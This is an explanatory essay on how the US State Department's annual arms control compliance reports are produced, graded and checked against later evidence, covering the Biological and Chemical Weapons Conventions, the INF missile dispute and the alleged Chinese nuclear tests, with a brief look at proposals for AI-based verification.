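# US arms control compliance reports as a model for judging compliance with AI agreements

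## What is the compliance report, and how is it made?

Every year the US State Department prepares a report for Congress on whether the United States and other countries have kept their promises to limit or give up weapons. The latest public edition is *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), and officials usually call the series the compliance report. Congress wants it to list suspected breaches, estimate the harm to US security, and advise on what to do. The report is a national assessment, meaning one government's judgement of whether others are keeping an agreement, rather than a finding by an international body. States that agreed to limit AI would need some way to judge one another's compliance, and the US government has been judging compliance with weapons agreements, partly in public, since 1984.

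Verification means gathering and weighing evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Some evidence comes with the other side's cooperation, as when inspectors walk through a factory. Other evidence comes from national technical means, a state's own methods of monitoring others remotely, such as satellites and signals collection. The SALT agreements on Soviet and American missiles relied on national technical means, according to *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (2020), a history Christopher Ford wrote as an assistant secretary of state. Routine on-site inspection came only with the INF Treaty of 1987 and the START treaty of 1991.

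People sometimes describe the compliance report as a substitute for inspectors. That description fits the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which has banned biological and toxin weapons since 1975 but has no inspection body. Its 186 members have made a political but not legal commitment to file yearly declarations called confidence-building measures, and just over 110 did so in 2024. When a laboratory looks suspicious, the only judgement available is often one that a national government has made from intelligence.

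Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects member countries. It verified the destruction of the last declared American stockpiles in 2023. That leaves national assessments to address mostly whether a country left anything off its declaration. By Ford's account, the 2005 compliance report found Russia's chemical declarations incomplete, and in 2010 US officials wrote that they could not tell whether the declarations were complete.

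### Origins

In its arms control authorisation for fiscal year 1984, Congress ordered the President to report on whether the Soviet Union was complying with its agreements. Ronald Reagan had already set up an interagency committee on Soviet compliance, chaired by his national security adviser, and he sent the first report on 23 January 1984. The fact sheet preserved by the Reagan Library (1984) covers seven issues, including biological and toxin weapons, a large radar in Siberia, and the encryption of missile-test signals that American monitors needed to read. For each issue, officials set out the legal status of the agreement, what it obliged the Soviets to do, the question under study, and the finding. Only some of their charges have held up since.

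A November 1985 law made the report an annual requirement. Reagan (1985) sent that December's report in classified and unclassified versions, and George Bush (1991), in *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Report on Soviet Noncompliance*, did the same. The report's scope widened after the Soviet Union dissolved. Ford says a 1994 statute added other countries, but according to the State Department, the 1993 edition already raised questions about China and Iran. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which was separate from the State Department, prepared the early editions. It closed in 1999, and the State Department took over its work.

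The report is described as annual, but it has not always come out every year. Ford's history goes from the 2005 edition to the 2010 edition, whose finding on the Open Skies Treaty (an agreement to permit observation flights) covered 2004 through 2008.

### The statute

Section 2593a of title 22 of the U.S. Code currently requires the President to submit the report by 15 April each year to the foreign relations, armed services and intelligence committees in each chamber of Congress. It does not require the report to be published. The deadline has not always been met. The 2014 edition came out in July, and in 2020 the State Department sent Congress an executive summary on 15 April but held back the full text for a declassification review.

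Paragraph (a)(3) requires the President to assess the United States' own adherence in detail, describe how each agency ensures it, and compile any substantive questions raised during the year along with any corrective action.

Paragraph (a)(4) covers compliance by other countries. For each agreement with an open compliance question, the report must describe the issue and the efforts to settle it with the other country. It must also assess any damage to US interests and recommend a response. Paragraph (a)(5) adds a separate discussion of material breaches of nuclear nonproliferation commitments, including their combined military significance.

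The most demanding provision is (a)(6), which Congress added in 1999. It requires the report to identify "each and every question" about other countries' compliance, in unclassified form as far as practicable. A question is a much lower threshold than a proven breach, so officials cannot leave a matter out merely because they are unsure about it. Subsection (d), from the same year, requires every significant issue reported since 1995 to reappear until it is resolved and the President reports the resolution to Congress in detail.

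Because of this duty, the 2025 edition includes an entry on Burma even though the State Department had no new concerns or analysis to offer about Burma's past nuclear work. The entry refers readers to the 2011 and 2012 editions.

Under subsection (b), the President may put sensitive material in classified annexes. At a minimum, the annexes must summarise in detail the information, analysis and conclusions that the intelligence agencies supplied on possible breaches. A committee member with clearance can therefore compare what the agencies concluded with what the State Department wrote. Under subsection (c), if two consecutive reports find that a country is not in full compliance with its nonproliferation commitments, the second must set out what the United States needs to do to compensate.

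Despite its heading, "Annual report", subsection (e) applies only in years when the President has missed the 15 April deadline. It then requires the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the US intelligence agencies, to send Congress a detailed assessment of other countries' adherence by 15 June. If policy officials delay the report, the intelligence chief therefore has to produce an assessment without them. Congress wrote this version in 2015, replacing a 2013 requirement for a yearly briefing. The U.S. Code leaves unclear whether delivering an executive summary on 15 April is enough to avoid the requirement.

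### From evidence to finding

North Korea's nuclear entry in the 2025 edition is a useful example because it draws on several kinds of evidence and on both law and political promises. The State Department lists its inputs as intelligence collection, cooperative verification measures, open sources, diplomacy and whatever the country itself provides. For North Korea, the public text relies heavily on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks civilian nuclear programmes. The IAEA reported that a reactor at Yongbyon had stopped between mid-August and mid-October 2024, long enough to refuel it, and a state can reprocess the spent fuel. North Korean state media also published photographs of Kim Jong Un touring a uranium enrichment plant. American officials judged the reactor activity consistent with continued production of material for bombs. The unclassified version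 omits anything that satellites or intercepts added.

Officials then do a legal analysis, comparing the evidence with the precise language of each obligation. Because North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, they found it in violation of that treaty as of that date. They also found it in continuing violation of its IAEA safeguards obligations, which in their view still applied after the withdrawal. Finally, they found that it was not adhering to three political deals, the latest of which was the 2018 Singapore statement.

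The State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability led work on the 2025 report, relying on the intelligence agencies for the underlying facts. That bureau no longer exists. Thomas DiNanno (2026), the under secretary in charge, told senators in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* that a July 2025 reorganisation had merged it with the nonproliferation bureau, and that the two had often been at odds. The U.S. Code's *Assistant Secretary of State for Verification and Compliance* makes the holder of that post responsible for the verification and compliance material in paragraphs (4) to (6).

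The draft then needs the concurrence of the Director of National Intelligence, while the Secretaries of Defense and Energy and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must only be consulted. If the State Department wanted to accuse or spare a country for diplomatic reasons, it could override an objection from the Pentagon, but the statute does not let it override one from the Director. Until 1999, the intelligence chief was one of the officials whom the arms control agency consulted. Congress strengthened the role in the same law that moved the report to the State Department. The check still operates within one administration, since the Director and the Secretary of State serve the same President.

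The State Department warns that some findings and concerns may appear only in SECRET or TOP SECRET annexes, so a country's absence from the unclassified report is weak evidence of compliance. Findings can also move from classified to public reporting. Ford notes that the public editions of 2017 and 2018 mentioned the voluntary moratoria on nuclear testing without judging any country, and pointed to more highly classified reporting. In the 2019 public edition, officials stated that Russia had conducted tests with a nuclear yield.

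### The grades

The 2025 edition uses a small set of terms, chosen according to how sure the US government is and whether the commitment was legally binding. It uses "compliance" for legally binding commitments and "adherence" for political ones.

| What the US government has concluded | Binding obligation | Political commitment |
|---|---|---|
| A breach occurred | Violation (or non-compliance) | Non-adherence |
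| There is reason to suspect a breach, but the facts or the law remain uncertain | Compliance concern | Adherence concern |
| The only worry is about future conduct | No finding | No finding |

A violation is any action or omission by a state that the United States "has determined is contrary to that State's obligations", regardless of its seriousness or intent. According to Ford, US officials applied the same word to Russia's limits on observation flights over Kaliningrad and to its deployment of a banned cruise missile. The term "compliance concern" is similarly broad. It covers both cases where analysts do not know what happened in a building and cases where they know exactly what happened but lawyers disagree about whether the treaty forbids it, so readers cannot tell from the label alone which applies.

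The Reagan administration's 1984 report graded its findings by certainty. It found outright violations in some cases, an "almost certain" one in the case of the Siberian radar, "probable" ones for two missile issues and a "likely" one for underground nuclear tests. It also used "violation" loosely, for political commitments as well as treaties. The modern scheme no longer uses the word for political commitments, and it has dropped the intermediate grades. This gives "violation" a firmer meaning, but "concern" now covers everything from a faint suspicion to a near-certainty.

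The State Department does not always follow the table exactly. On Burma, it wrote that the evidence did not support a finding of violation in 2024, but added that the United States "remains concerned" about Burma's lack of transparency, which does not quite match either grade. Nor has it always followed the rule on future conduct. After Russia suspended a plutonium disposal agreement in 2016, the 2017 to 2019 editions included a finding that the suspension was not itself a violation but raised concerns about Russia's future adherence.

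### The American self-assessment

The United States also assesses its own compliance, and in the 2025 edition it found that it had met all of its obligations during 2024. Outsiders can check much of this for chemical weapons, because OPCW inspectors watched the stockpile being destroyed, but for biological weapons the claim rests on the government's word. Paragraph (a)(3) requires a compilation of the questions raised about American conduct, but the public self-assessment lists none. It addresses them only with a general statement that when other countries formally raised a legitimate concern, the United States reviewed the matter to confirm that it was in compliance.

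The entry on New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, shows that a finding of compliance can depend heavily on legal judgement. Since 2023 the United States had withheld data updates, notifications, missile-test telemetry and access for Russian inspectors. The State Department called these steps lawful countermeasures against earlier Russian violations, noted that the United States had stayed within the treaty's central limits, and judged it compliant. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe raises a similar issue. US officials had held for years that Russia's 2007 suspension of that treaty had no legal basis. In December 2023 the United States suspended it too, citing Russia's withdrawal and its war in Ukraine as a fundamental change of circumstances. The American legal position may well be the better one in both cases, but the US government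 was judging its own legal arguments.

### The latest edition

The April 2025 edition covers calendar year 2024. No public edition from 2026 has turned up.

The most serious new charge since then came in a speech rather than a compliance report, when DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February 2026 that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, this was the first direct US accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the 1996 test ban treaty; the 2019 compliance report had raised only "concerns". TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* pointed out that the April 2025 report did not mention such tests. In it, the State Department reported no new issues under the testing moratoria, only continuing concern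 about China and Russia. Section 2593a does not apply to speeches, so DiNanno did not need the intelligence chief's concurrence, though officials presumably cleared the charge with the intelligence agencies in some other way.

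## How does the report judge a treaty that has no inspectors?

The BWC chapter of the April 2025 edition judges four countries, although the treaty has no inspectors. It finds Russia and North Korea in violation and lists Iran and China as compliance concerns, the lower grade.

### Purpose as the test

Article I of the BWC bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no protective, preventive or other peaceful justification. It also bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. Article II requires each member to destroy any of these items it already held or divert them to peaceful use.

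The treaty doesn't list forbidden germs or set a limit in grams. A vaccine laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, and a weapons team could grow the same bacteria in the same equipment. Quantity settles some cases, since nobody needs tonnes of anthrax to test a vaccine, but at laboratory scale, whether work is lawful depends mostly on its purpose. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that some specialists increasingly think true verification may be impossible for this reason. Negotiators spent years on a verification scheme, but the United States refused to support it in 2001.

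The State Department works from its own definition. It counts something as a state biological warfare programme only if it is a "leadership-approved effort" to obtain, develop, alter, make or keep biological agents as actual or potential weapons. Such a programme would probably include one or more of the following:

- research, acquisition, production, testing or similar work on agents or dispersal devices, for use as a weapon;
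- facilities that produce agents or dispersal devices, or that the state intends for that purpose;
- training, doctrine or plans for using an agent as a weapon;
- use or attempted use of an agent as a weapon.

The first two indicators raise the Article I problem again, because an analyst has to know the purpose before deciding whether they are met. Training and doctrine would be much better evidence of purpose, since a public health institute has no use for an attack plan, but they are hard to observe without an intercept or a defector. None of the four public entries cites any training, doctrine or actual use of a biological weapon.

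### The two violations

Each country entry has the same four parts: the finding, the conduct it is based on, an analysis of that conduct under the treaty's text, and the efforts to resolve the matter. The Russian entry shows how these parts relate.

The report finds that Russia maintains an offensive programme and is violating Articles I and II. In the section on conduct, officials wrote that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme rather than dismantling it. They pointed to renovations worth millions of dollars, still under way in 2024, at a Defence Ministry institute in Sergiyev Posad where Soviet scientists once worked on turning viruses into weapons. In the analysis, they noted that Boris Yeltsin confirmed in 1992 that the Soviet programme had existed, that Russia has since supplied no evidence that it ended key activities, and that Russian law makes it a crime to disclose information about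 the old programme. The last section records that the two governments did not discuss the subject in 2024, and it lists American sanctions.

This is a decent circumstantial case. The history is solid because a Russian president admitted it. The evidence about the present is thinner. Officials say the renovated infrastructure "could support" an offensive programme, but that is also true of much biodefence infrastructure. The public text does not show what justifies going from "could" to the flat statement that a programme exists.

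The gap between the public evidence and the finding is wider for North Korea. The State Department assesses that the country has a dedicated, national-level offensive programme and has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s. Almost all the supporting evidence concerns what North Korea can do. It can produce bacteria, viruses and toxins, its State Academy of Sciences has reported work with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and it could probably deliver agents with sprayers or poison pens. Many countries with a modern biology sector could do most of that. The finding may well be right, but readers without a security clearance have to take it on trust that North Korea has a weapons programme and not just the ability to run one.

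### The two concerns

The entry on Iran is the most open of the four about what the United States does not know. The report judges that Iran has not abandoned its intention to research agents and toxins for offensive purposes, and that it keeps the flexibility to turn lawful health and biodefence research into production of lethal agents if its leaders ask. The United States does not know whether those leaders have issued any directive to maintain that flexibility. The report also concedes that some of Iran's permitted research and drug production is hard to distinguish from work the treaty would prohibit. It raises concerns about sophisticated toxin research, a capacity to produce on demand, and projects at military-linked universities on bioregulators, which are substances that control processes in the body.

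The Iranian case lacks evidence of leadership approval, which is part of the official definition. This is probably why the case remains a concern, although the entry does not say so.

The State Department assesses that China had an offensive biological weapons programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, with production at two sites, in Beijing and Lingbao, before 1972. China reportedly made weapons from ricin, botulinum toxins and the bacteria that cause anthrax, cholera, plague and tularemia. It joined the treaty in 1984, so by the department's dates the programme ran for some years while China was a member. The department does not draw that conclusion in its finding, which is only that the United States lacks the information to determine whether China eliminated the programme, as Article II requires. The department is also concerned about research on marine and other toxins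 at military medical institutions, which continued in 2024.

The entry also includes a judgment that China "probably is capable of using" publicly available AI tools to advance work with biological weapons applications. That is a guess about ability, and it would hold for any country with competent biologists and internet access. The Washington Times (2025) reported that China's military "is using" AI in the effort, which shows that officials cannot count on news coverage to preserve a carefully chosen hedge.

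The two grades differ in what the government is prepared to assert about the present. It asserts that Russia and North Korea have current programmes. For Iran it asserts an intention and a capability, and for China an old programme that is not known to have ended. A country's grade can change. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019) shows that the government then had insufficient information on Russia under Article II, much as it does on China now. New intelligence or a new reading of old intelligence could explain the change, but an outsider can't tell which from the 2025 text.

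### Declarations as evidence

The yearly declarations under the BWC, called confidence-building measures (CBMs), date from 1987, and members expanded the forms in 1991. The number submitted each year has risen steadily and passed 100 in 2023. In all four country entries, officials treat gaps in these declarations as part of the evidence.

| Country | What it has filed | What US officials hold against it | 2025 verdict |
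|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Yearly returns | "Nothing new to declare" on biodefence research; no Defence Ministry site ever listed | Violation |
| North Korea | One return, in 1990 | It reported nothing relevant, and no return has followed | Violation |
| Iran | Two returns since 2011 | Both were incomplete | Concern |
| China | A return every year since 1989 | No mention of the past programme, the two suspected plants or marine toxin research | Concern |

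Diligence in filing does not track the verdict. Russia files every year and is in violation, while Iran rarely files and is a concern.

The argument for counting a missing declaration against a state is that members promised to file, and that the forms are meant to clear up the ambiguity that makes the BWC hard to judge. If failing to file has no consequences, a state with something to hide won't file. The State Department takes roughly this view of Iran, writing that consistent and complete declarations might help clarify its activities.

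The argument against treating a missing form as evidence of a violation is that too many states fail to file. About 75 members, or four in ten, filed nothing in 2024, and only two of them, Iran and North Korea, have an entry in the chapter. Suppose nearly all of the 75 are innocent. Then an innocent state fails to file about 40% of the time and a guilty one at most 100% of the time, so a missing form can multiply the odds of guilt by no more than two and a half. Odds of 1 to 50 would become 1 to 20 at most. Many governments also lack the staff to fill in the forms, and the promise to file them was political, so breaking it does not violate Article I.

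A selective omission is stronger evidence, because a lack of staff does not easily explain why a state files every year but never mentions a particular military institute. But an omission is suspicious only if the site belonged on the form, and analysts need other information to establish that. China's failure to mention Lingbao is damning, but only if Lingbao made weapons. The declaration can therefore support an intelligence judgement but not replace it.

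The State Department already handles simple failures to file more neatly elsewhere. In the chapter on the Vienna Document, a political agreement on exchanging military information in Europe, it found that Armenia "did not adhere", citing its failure to provide annual information. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) chapter has no equivalent finding for missing confidence-building measure (CBM) reports. Grading these separately would fault a country for not filing without treating the failure as a sign of secret weapons.

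### What inspectors change

The CWC is a useful comparison because it has inspectors, and the same government judges many of the same countries' compliance with it. The government's findings appear in a separate document, which the Senate required in 1997 as Condition 10(C) of its consent to the treaty. The condition reverses the usual default by requiring the President to either certify compliance or explain the problem for each country on an intelligence monitoring list. Officials can therefore withhold a certificate without alleging a breach.

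The U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024), which covers 2023, has these findings:

- Burma is in non-compliance because it never declared its past programme or destroyed an old production plant near Tonbo. A stockpile may remain there.
- Iran is in non-compliance because it did not declare chemical weapons it transferred to Libya, its full holdings of riot control agents such as tear gas, or all its production facilities. It is also pursuing drug-based incapacitating agents for offensive purposes.
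- Russia is in non-compliance because it used Novichok nerve agents in assassination attempts in 2018 and 2020, used riot control agents as a method of warfare in Ukraine, and keeps an undeclared programme.
- Syria is in non-compliance because it used chemical weapons more than fifty times after joining in 2013, filed an incomplete declaration, and retains weapons.
- China cannot be certified, because of its research on drug-based agents and toxins.

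A newer edition came out on 15 April 2025. Five weeks later the department's spokesperson announced an addendum that found Sudan in non-compliance for using chemical weapons in 2024 (Bruce, 2025, *Imposing Measures On Sudan For Its Use Of Chemical Weapons*). In July the United States (2025) told the OPCW that it welcomed the committee Sudan had set up to investigate the charge.

OPCW inspectors are very good at checking what states declare. According to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, 14 states have declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities, and by August 2025 all of them had been destroyed or converted to peaceful use. National intelligence is most useful when a state has declared nothing, as with the plant at Tonbo, and in deciding who was responsible for an attack. By January 2023, the OPCW and an earlier joint body with the UN had attributed nine attacks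 in Syria to the government, compared with the American count of more than fifty. The two counts don't necessarily conflict, because the international teams investigated particular incidents and published their reasoning, while the United States could count attacks using evidence it didn't publish.

The inspectors also found evidence themselves. Samples they took in Syria in April 2023 contained traces of several undeclared warfare agents. The inspectors gained far better access after the Assad government fell. A UN official told the Security Council that information given to the OPCW pointed to more than a hundred possible sites beyond those declared (Rev, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26*, 2026). In May 2026 an OPCW team identified dozens of chemical munitions, according to a British statement reprinted by IDSA (2026), an Indian research institute. Such searches need money, and Koblentz's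 *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026) reports that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

Inspectors can also make a national accusation more credible. After the 2018 Novichok poisoning in England, the OPCW confirmed the British identification of the agent. In the 2024 report, American officials treated Russian use of chloropicrin, a choking agent, in Ukraine as a concern based on Ukrainian reports. By July 2025 the United States was calling it a clear violation. FDD's *Syria Acts To Adhere to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank, reports that OPCW-designated laboratories had found riot control agents in samples from Ukraine, and that an American government laboratory had also identified chloropicrin. The international result therefore supports the American findings on riot control agents but not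 on chloropicrin. The biological findings have no comparable international support.

The CWC also has a stronger tool, the challenge inspection, in which one member demands that the OPCW inspect a suspect site in another, whether or not the site has been declared. Condition 10(C) requires the President to report any American steps to start one. The U.S. State Department lists none for 2023 and says it usually prefers to try diplomacy first. In October 2023, the United States joined six other governments in putting formal questions to Russia about tear gas, after Russian state television broadcast a soldier describing its use. Russia called the soldiers' statements a "misunderstanding". There appears to be no public record of any state requesting a challenge inspection.

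### The proposal to verify the BWC with AI

On 23 September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise, because the United States had resisted verification for more than two decades. According to Fluegel, Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel saw a political opening in the speech but noted in December that no further action had followed.

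Jean Pascal Zanders, a chemical and biological weapons specialist, described what happened next in *A very thin gruel, indeed* (The Trench, 2026). The White House and the State Department published no plan, and the American delegation held a lunchtime event at the BWC meetings in Geneva that December instead of submitting a working paper. DiNanno, the under secretary, suggested that AI could help states complete their CBMs, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, trace the source of an attack and improve the screening of DNA orders. He mentioned verification itself only at the end, without connecting it to AI.

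Several items on that list would help a national assessment. Software could compare a country's published toxin research with its CBMs far faster than a team of analysts, and for all 186 members instead of only the few already under suspicion. That would produce more leads like those in the Chinese entry, but it would not show whether Iran's leaders had given an order unless someone had already collected evidence of one.

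The wider talks have moved slowly. In December 2025 Russia blocked the agenda of the annual members' meeting, and a working group considering a new body on compliance and verification ran out of time. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that after its August 2026 session the group had five negotiating days left to finish recommendations in seven areas, including verification, for a review conference in 2027. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that when the group met again on 7 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told it that the treaty still has no way to verify compliance. We have found no published design for the American system.

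## How well have its findings held up?

Outsiders can usually check an accusation about secret weapons only years later, after the accused government confesses or falls. Enough time has passed to check some of the American findings, and the results are mixed.

### The Soviet charges

In the January 1984 report, American officials accused the Soviet Union of running an offensive biological weapons programme and of helping to produce, supply and use toxins in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. They were right about the weapons programme and probably wrong about the toxins, but they combined the two charges in a single finding of violation and expressed the same confidence in both.

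The best public evidence for the first charge was an anthrax outbreak in April 1979 that killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological laboratory. Moscow blamed tainted meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and the best-known outside expert on the case, found that explanation plausible in the 1980s. Defectors then described an enormous secret programme, and when Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992, he also acknowledged that the military was responsible for the outbreak. When Meselson's own team got into the city, it found that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

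The toxin charge became known as "yellow rain". Refugees from Laos described aircraft dropping a yellow substance that made people ill, and in 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced that the United States had physical evidence of fungal toxins. The first sample was a leaf and stem from Cambodia. Moscow denied the charge. Meselson and his colleagues found that the yellow spots were mostly pollen and matched the droppings of wild honeybees, which defecate in swarms. American and British government laboratories also failed to find the toxins in most later samples. The United States has never withdrawn the charge and a few analysts still defend it, but many scientists reject it.

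Meselson was wrong about Sverdlovsk but right about yellow rain, probably because outsiders could examine the yellow spots under a microscope but could not investigate in Sverdlovsk until the Soviet Union had collapsed.

The 1984 charge about the Siberian radar near Krasnoyarsk also held up. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It is much easier to judge a radar the size of a large building from a satellite than to judge what a laboratory is for.

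### Cuba

In the edition published on 30 August 2005, the State Department named six countries, including Cuba, as possessing or pursuing biological weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Names Alleged Treaty Violators* describes an unusual split in the text. Policymakers believed that Cuba had "at least a limited offensive biological warfare research and development effort", but the intelligence agencies unanimously held that it was unclear whether Cuba had an active effort or had ever had one.

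John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, had used nearly the same words as the policymakers in a 2002 speech, and Fidel Castro had denied the charge. Whether intelligence supported Bolton became contentious when the Senate considered him for ambassador to the United Nations in 2005. The law already required the intelligence chief to concur in the compliance report. That requirement did not stop policymakers from publishing a charge that the agencies would not support, though readers could at least see the disagreement.

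Cuba was later dropped from the biological chapter, which covered seven countries in 2015 and only Russia in 2018, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The 2019 edition brought back China, Iran and North Korea, but not Cuba, and the 2025 edition has no Cuban entry either. No public evidence of a Cuban weapons programme appears to have emerged. The later chapters do not make clear whether officials decided that Cuba had ended such a programme or had never had one.

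The policymakers also went further than the intelligence analysts in another part of the 2005 edition, and there it turned out better. They stated flatly that North Korea had made nuclear weapons, although analysts disagreed on the point and the finding apparently relied on North Korea's own boasts. North Korea conducted its first nuclear test in October 2006.

### The Russian missile

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In July 2014 the State Department found Russia in violation for possessing, producing or flight-testing a cruise missile in that range. It did not publicly name the missile.

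The 2019 edition was far more detailed. Officials identified the missile as the 9M729 and explained how, in their view, Russia had hidden it. The treaty allowed a country to fly a cruise missile further than 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher on land if it was developing the missile for another use, such as on submarines. Russia first flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher at the Kapustin Yar range. It then flew the missile from a mobile launcher but kept those flights under 500 kilometres. Each set of tests could pass as lawful on its own, but if both used the same missile, Russia had a ground-launched weapon with a banned range.

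The argument depends on that condition, and the public text doesn't show how the United States knew it was met. Officials did say that the 9M729 was distinct from the 9M728, a shorter-range missile with similar features that Russia tested at the same site.

Russia denied the violation and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with target missiles, armed drones and a missile defence system in Europe. In January 2019 it displayed the missile's launch canister and gave the maximum range as 480 kilometres. NATO had called for more transparency from Russia in 2017, and by early 2019 the allies had issued two statements supporting the American finding. Their support is some evidence for it, since American officials had held more than a dozen NATO meetings on the issue, but it was not an independent investigation.

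The finding has held up well. Even *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, the Federation of American Scientists' hostile review of the 2020 edition, accepted that Russia had probably been in violation. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine, once over a distance of more than 1,200 kilometres. If that is right, Russia's claim that the missile had a maximum range of 480 kilometres was false.

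### Alleged Chinese nuclear tests

The American position on Chinese testing has moved back and forth. In the table, "year covered" is the calendar year that each edition assessed.

| Source | Year covered | What US officials said publicly about China |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 edition | 2018 | It "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" |
| 2020 edition | 2019 | Its activities raised concerns, and banned tests could not be ruled out |
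| 2021 edition | 2020 | Concerns continued, without the 2019 allegation |
| 2025 edition | 2024 | Concerns continued, with no new issues |
| February 2026 speech | n/a | It conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 |

News stories immediately misread the 2020 report's wording as a conclusion that China had conducted a nuclear test, an error Loftis (2020) corrected in *Assessing the 2020 Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Compliance Report*. Officials had pointed to explosive containment chambers, heavy excavation at the Lop Nur test site, and interruptions in data from monitoring stations in China. The test-ban organisation disputed the claim about the data, according to Bugos and Masterson (2021) in *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*.

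The 2021 edition covers the year of the alleged test. Its public text mentions possible preparations to use Lop Nur all year round and a lack of transparency, but no explosion. The evidence may have been in a classified annex, analysts may have found it later, or they may have changed their minds about a signal they already had. The US government has not said which.

The United States Delegation to the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026) records the specific charge Thomas DiNanno made in Geneva. He said that China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, that it used decoupling (setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic signal), and that its military hid the tests because it knew they broke its commitments. Seismic data cannot show motive, so that last claim must rest on other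 intelligence or on inference.

Officials released some of the seismic evidence over the next few weeks. According to the Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026), Assistant Secretary Christopher Yeaw cited a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nur that a station in Kazakhstan detected. He called it a "probable explosion", based on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes, and said it did not look like mining.

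The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs the international monitoring network. Its head, Robert Floyd, first said it had found no event matching a nuclear test on that date, according to Ynet's *US claims China conducted secret nuclear weapons test in 2020* (2026). On 17 February the CTBTO (2026) added that its network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, both far below the roughly 500 tonnes of TNT at which it can identify an explosion consistent with a nuclear test. Floyd said this data alone could not establish the cause with confidence.

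Other checks on China's alleged 2020 nuclear test were no more decisive. The Arms Control Association reports that NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal with strong compressional waves, which can indicate an explosion. But NORSAR added that earthquakes can look similar when only one good station records them, and that it could neither confirm nor refute the charge. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found nothing conclusive in satellite images.

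*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign policy institute SWP, takes the charge more seriously. It starts from an American estimate that the signal corresponds to about 10 tons of TNT. Decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity, can reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock. A decoupled explosion would therefore have had an actual yield of 200 to 400 tons, too large for the chemical explosions that the treaty permits. The second signal could have come from the cavity collapsing.

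This argument assumes decoupling to reach the yield that makes the event look nuclear. Without decoupling, 10 tons could be a chemical blast. The cavity explanation also has a problem, because a collapse should happen where the explosion did, and the CTBTO's published coordinates for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart. Location errors for such faint events may be large enough to explain the distance, so it doesn't refute the theory.

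China called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. Its suspicion about the motive is understandable, because Donald Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with others, and DiNanno presented the Chinese test as an explanation of that phrase. But China has made its own case harder to believe. According to Yeaw, it refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its Nevada site. China and Russia also declined a Biden administration invitation to visit the Nevada site.

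The test-ban treaty provides ways to investigate a disputed event, but only once the treaty enters into force, and neither China nor the United States has ratified it. Based on the public evidence, the event may have been an explosion, and it may have been nuclear. That evidence supports a "compliance concern" but not DiNanno's unqualified statement.

### Too vague, or too quick to blame

Critics have attacked the compliance report from opposite directions. Writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Spring and Dodge (*Annual Compliance Report*, 2012) called that year's edition "an exercise in ambiguity". They complained that it contained very few firm conclusions, and suspected that the causes were the Obama administration's policy preferences and a shortage of satellites and other monitoring. They also objected that it left out possible Russian breaches of the INF Treaty.

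They were partly right on that last point, since the State Department announced a violation two years later. But the missile they had in mind was the R-500, another name for the 9M728, which officials later took care to distinguish from the missile that was in violation. They also recommended the 2005 edition, which was about three times as long and included the Cuba charge, as the standard to copy.

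The Federation of American Scientists made nearly the reverse complaint in 2020. It argued that the Trump administration was using the compliance report to justify leaving treaties, while offering little evidence. In one of its examples, officials assessed that Russia had conducted nuclear tests with a nuclear yield, then wrote that they did not know how many, "if any", it had conducted in 2019. These statements are compatible, because the first is about the past in general and the second about one year, but they could easily mislead a reader.

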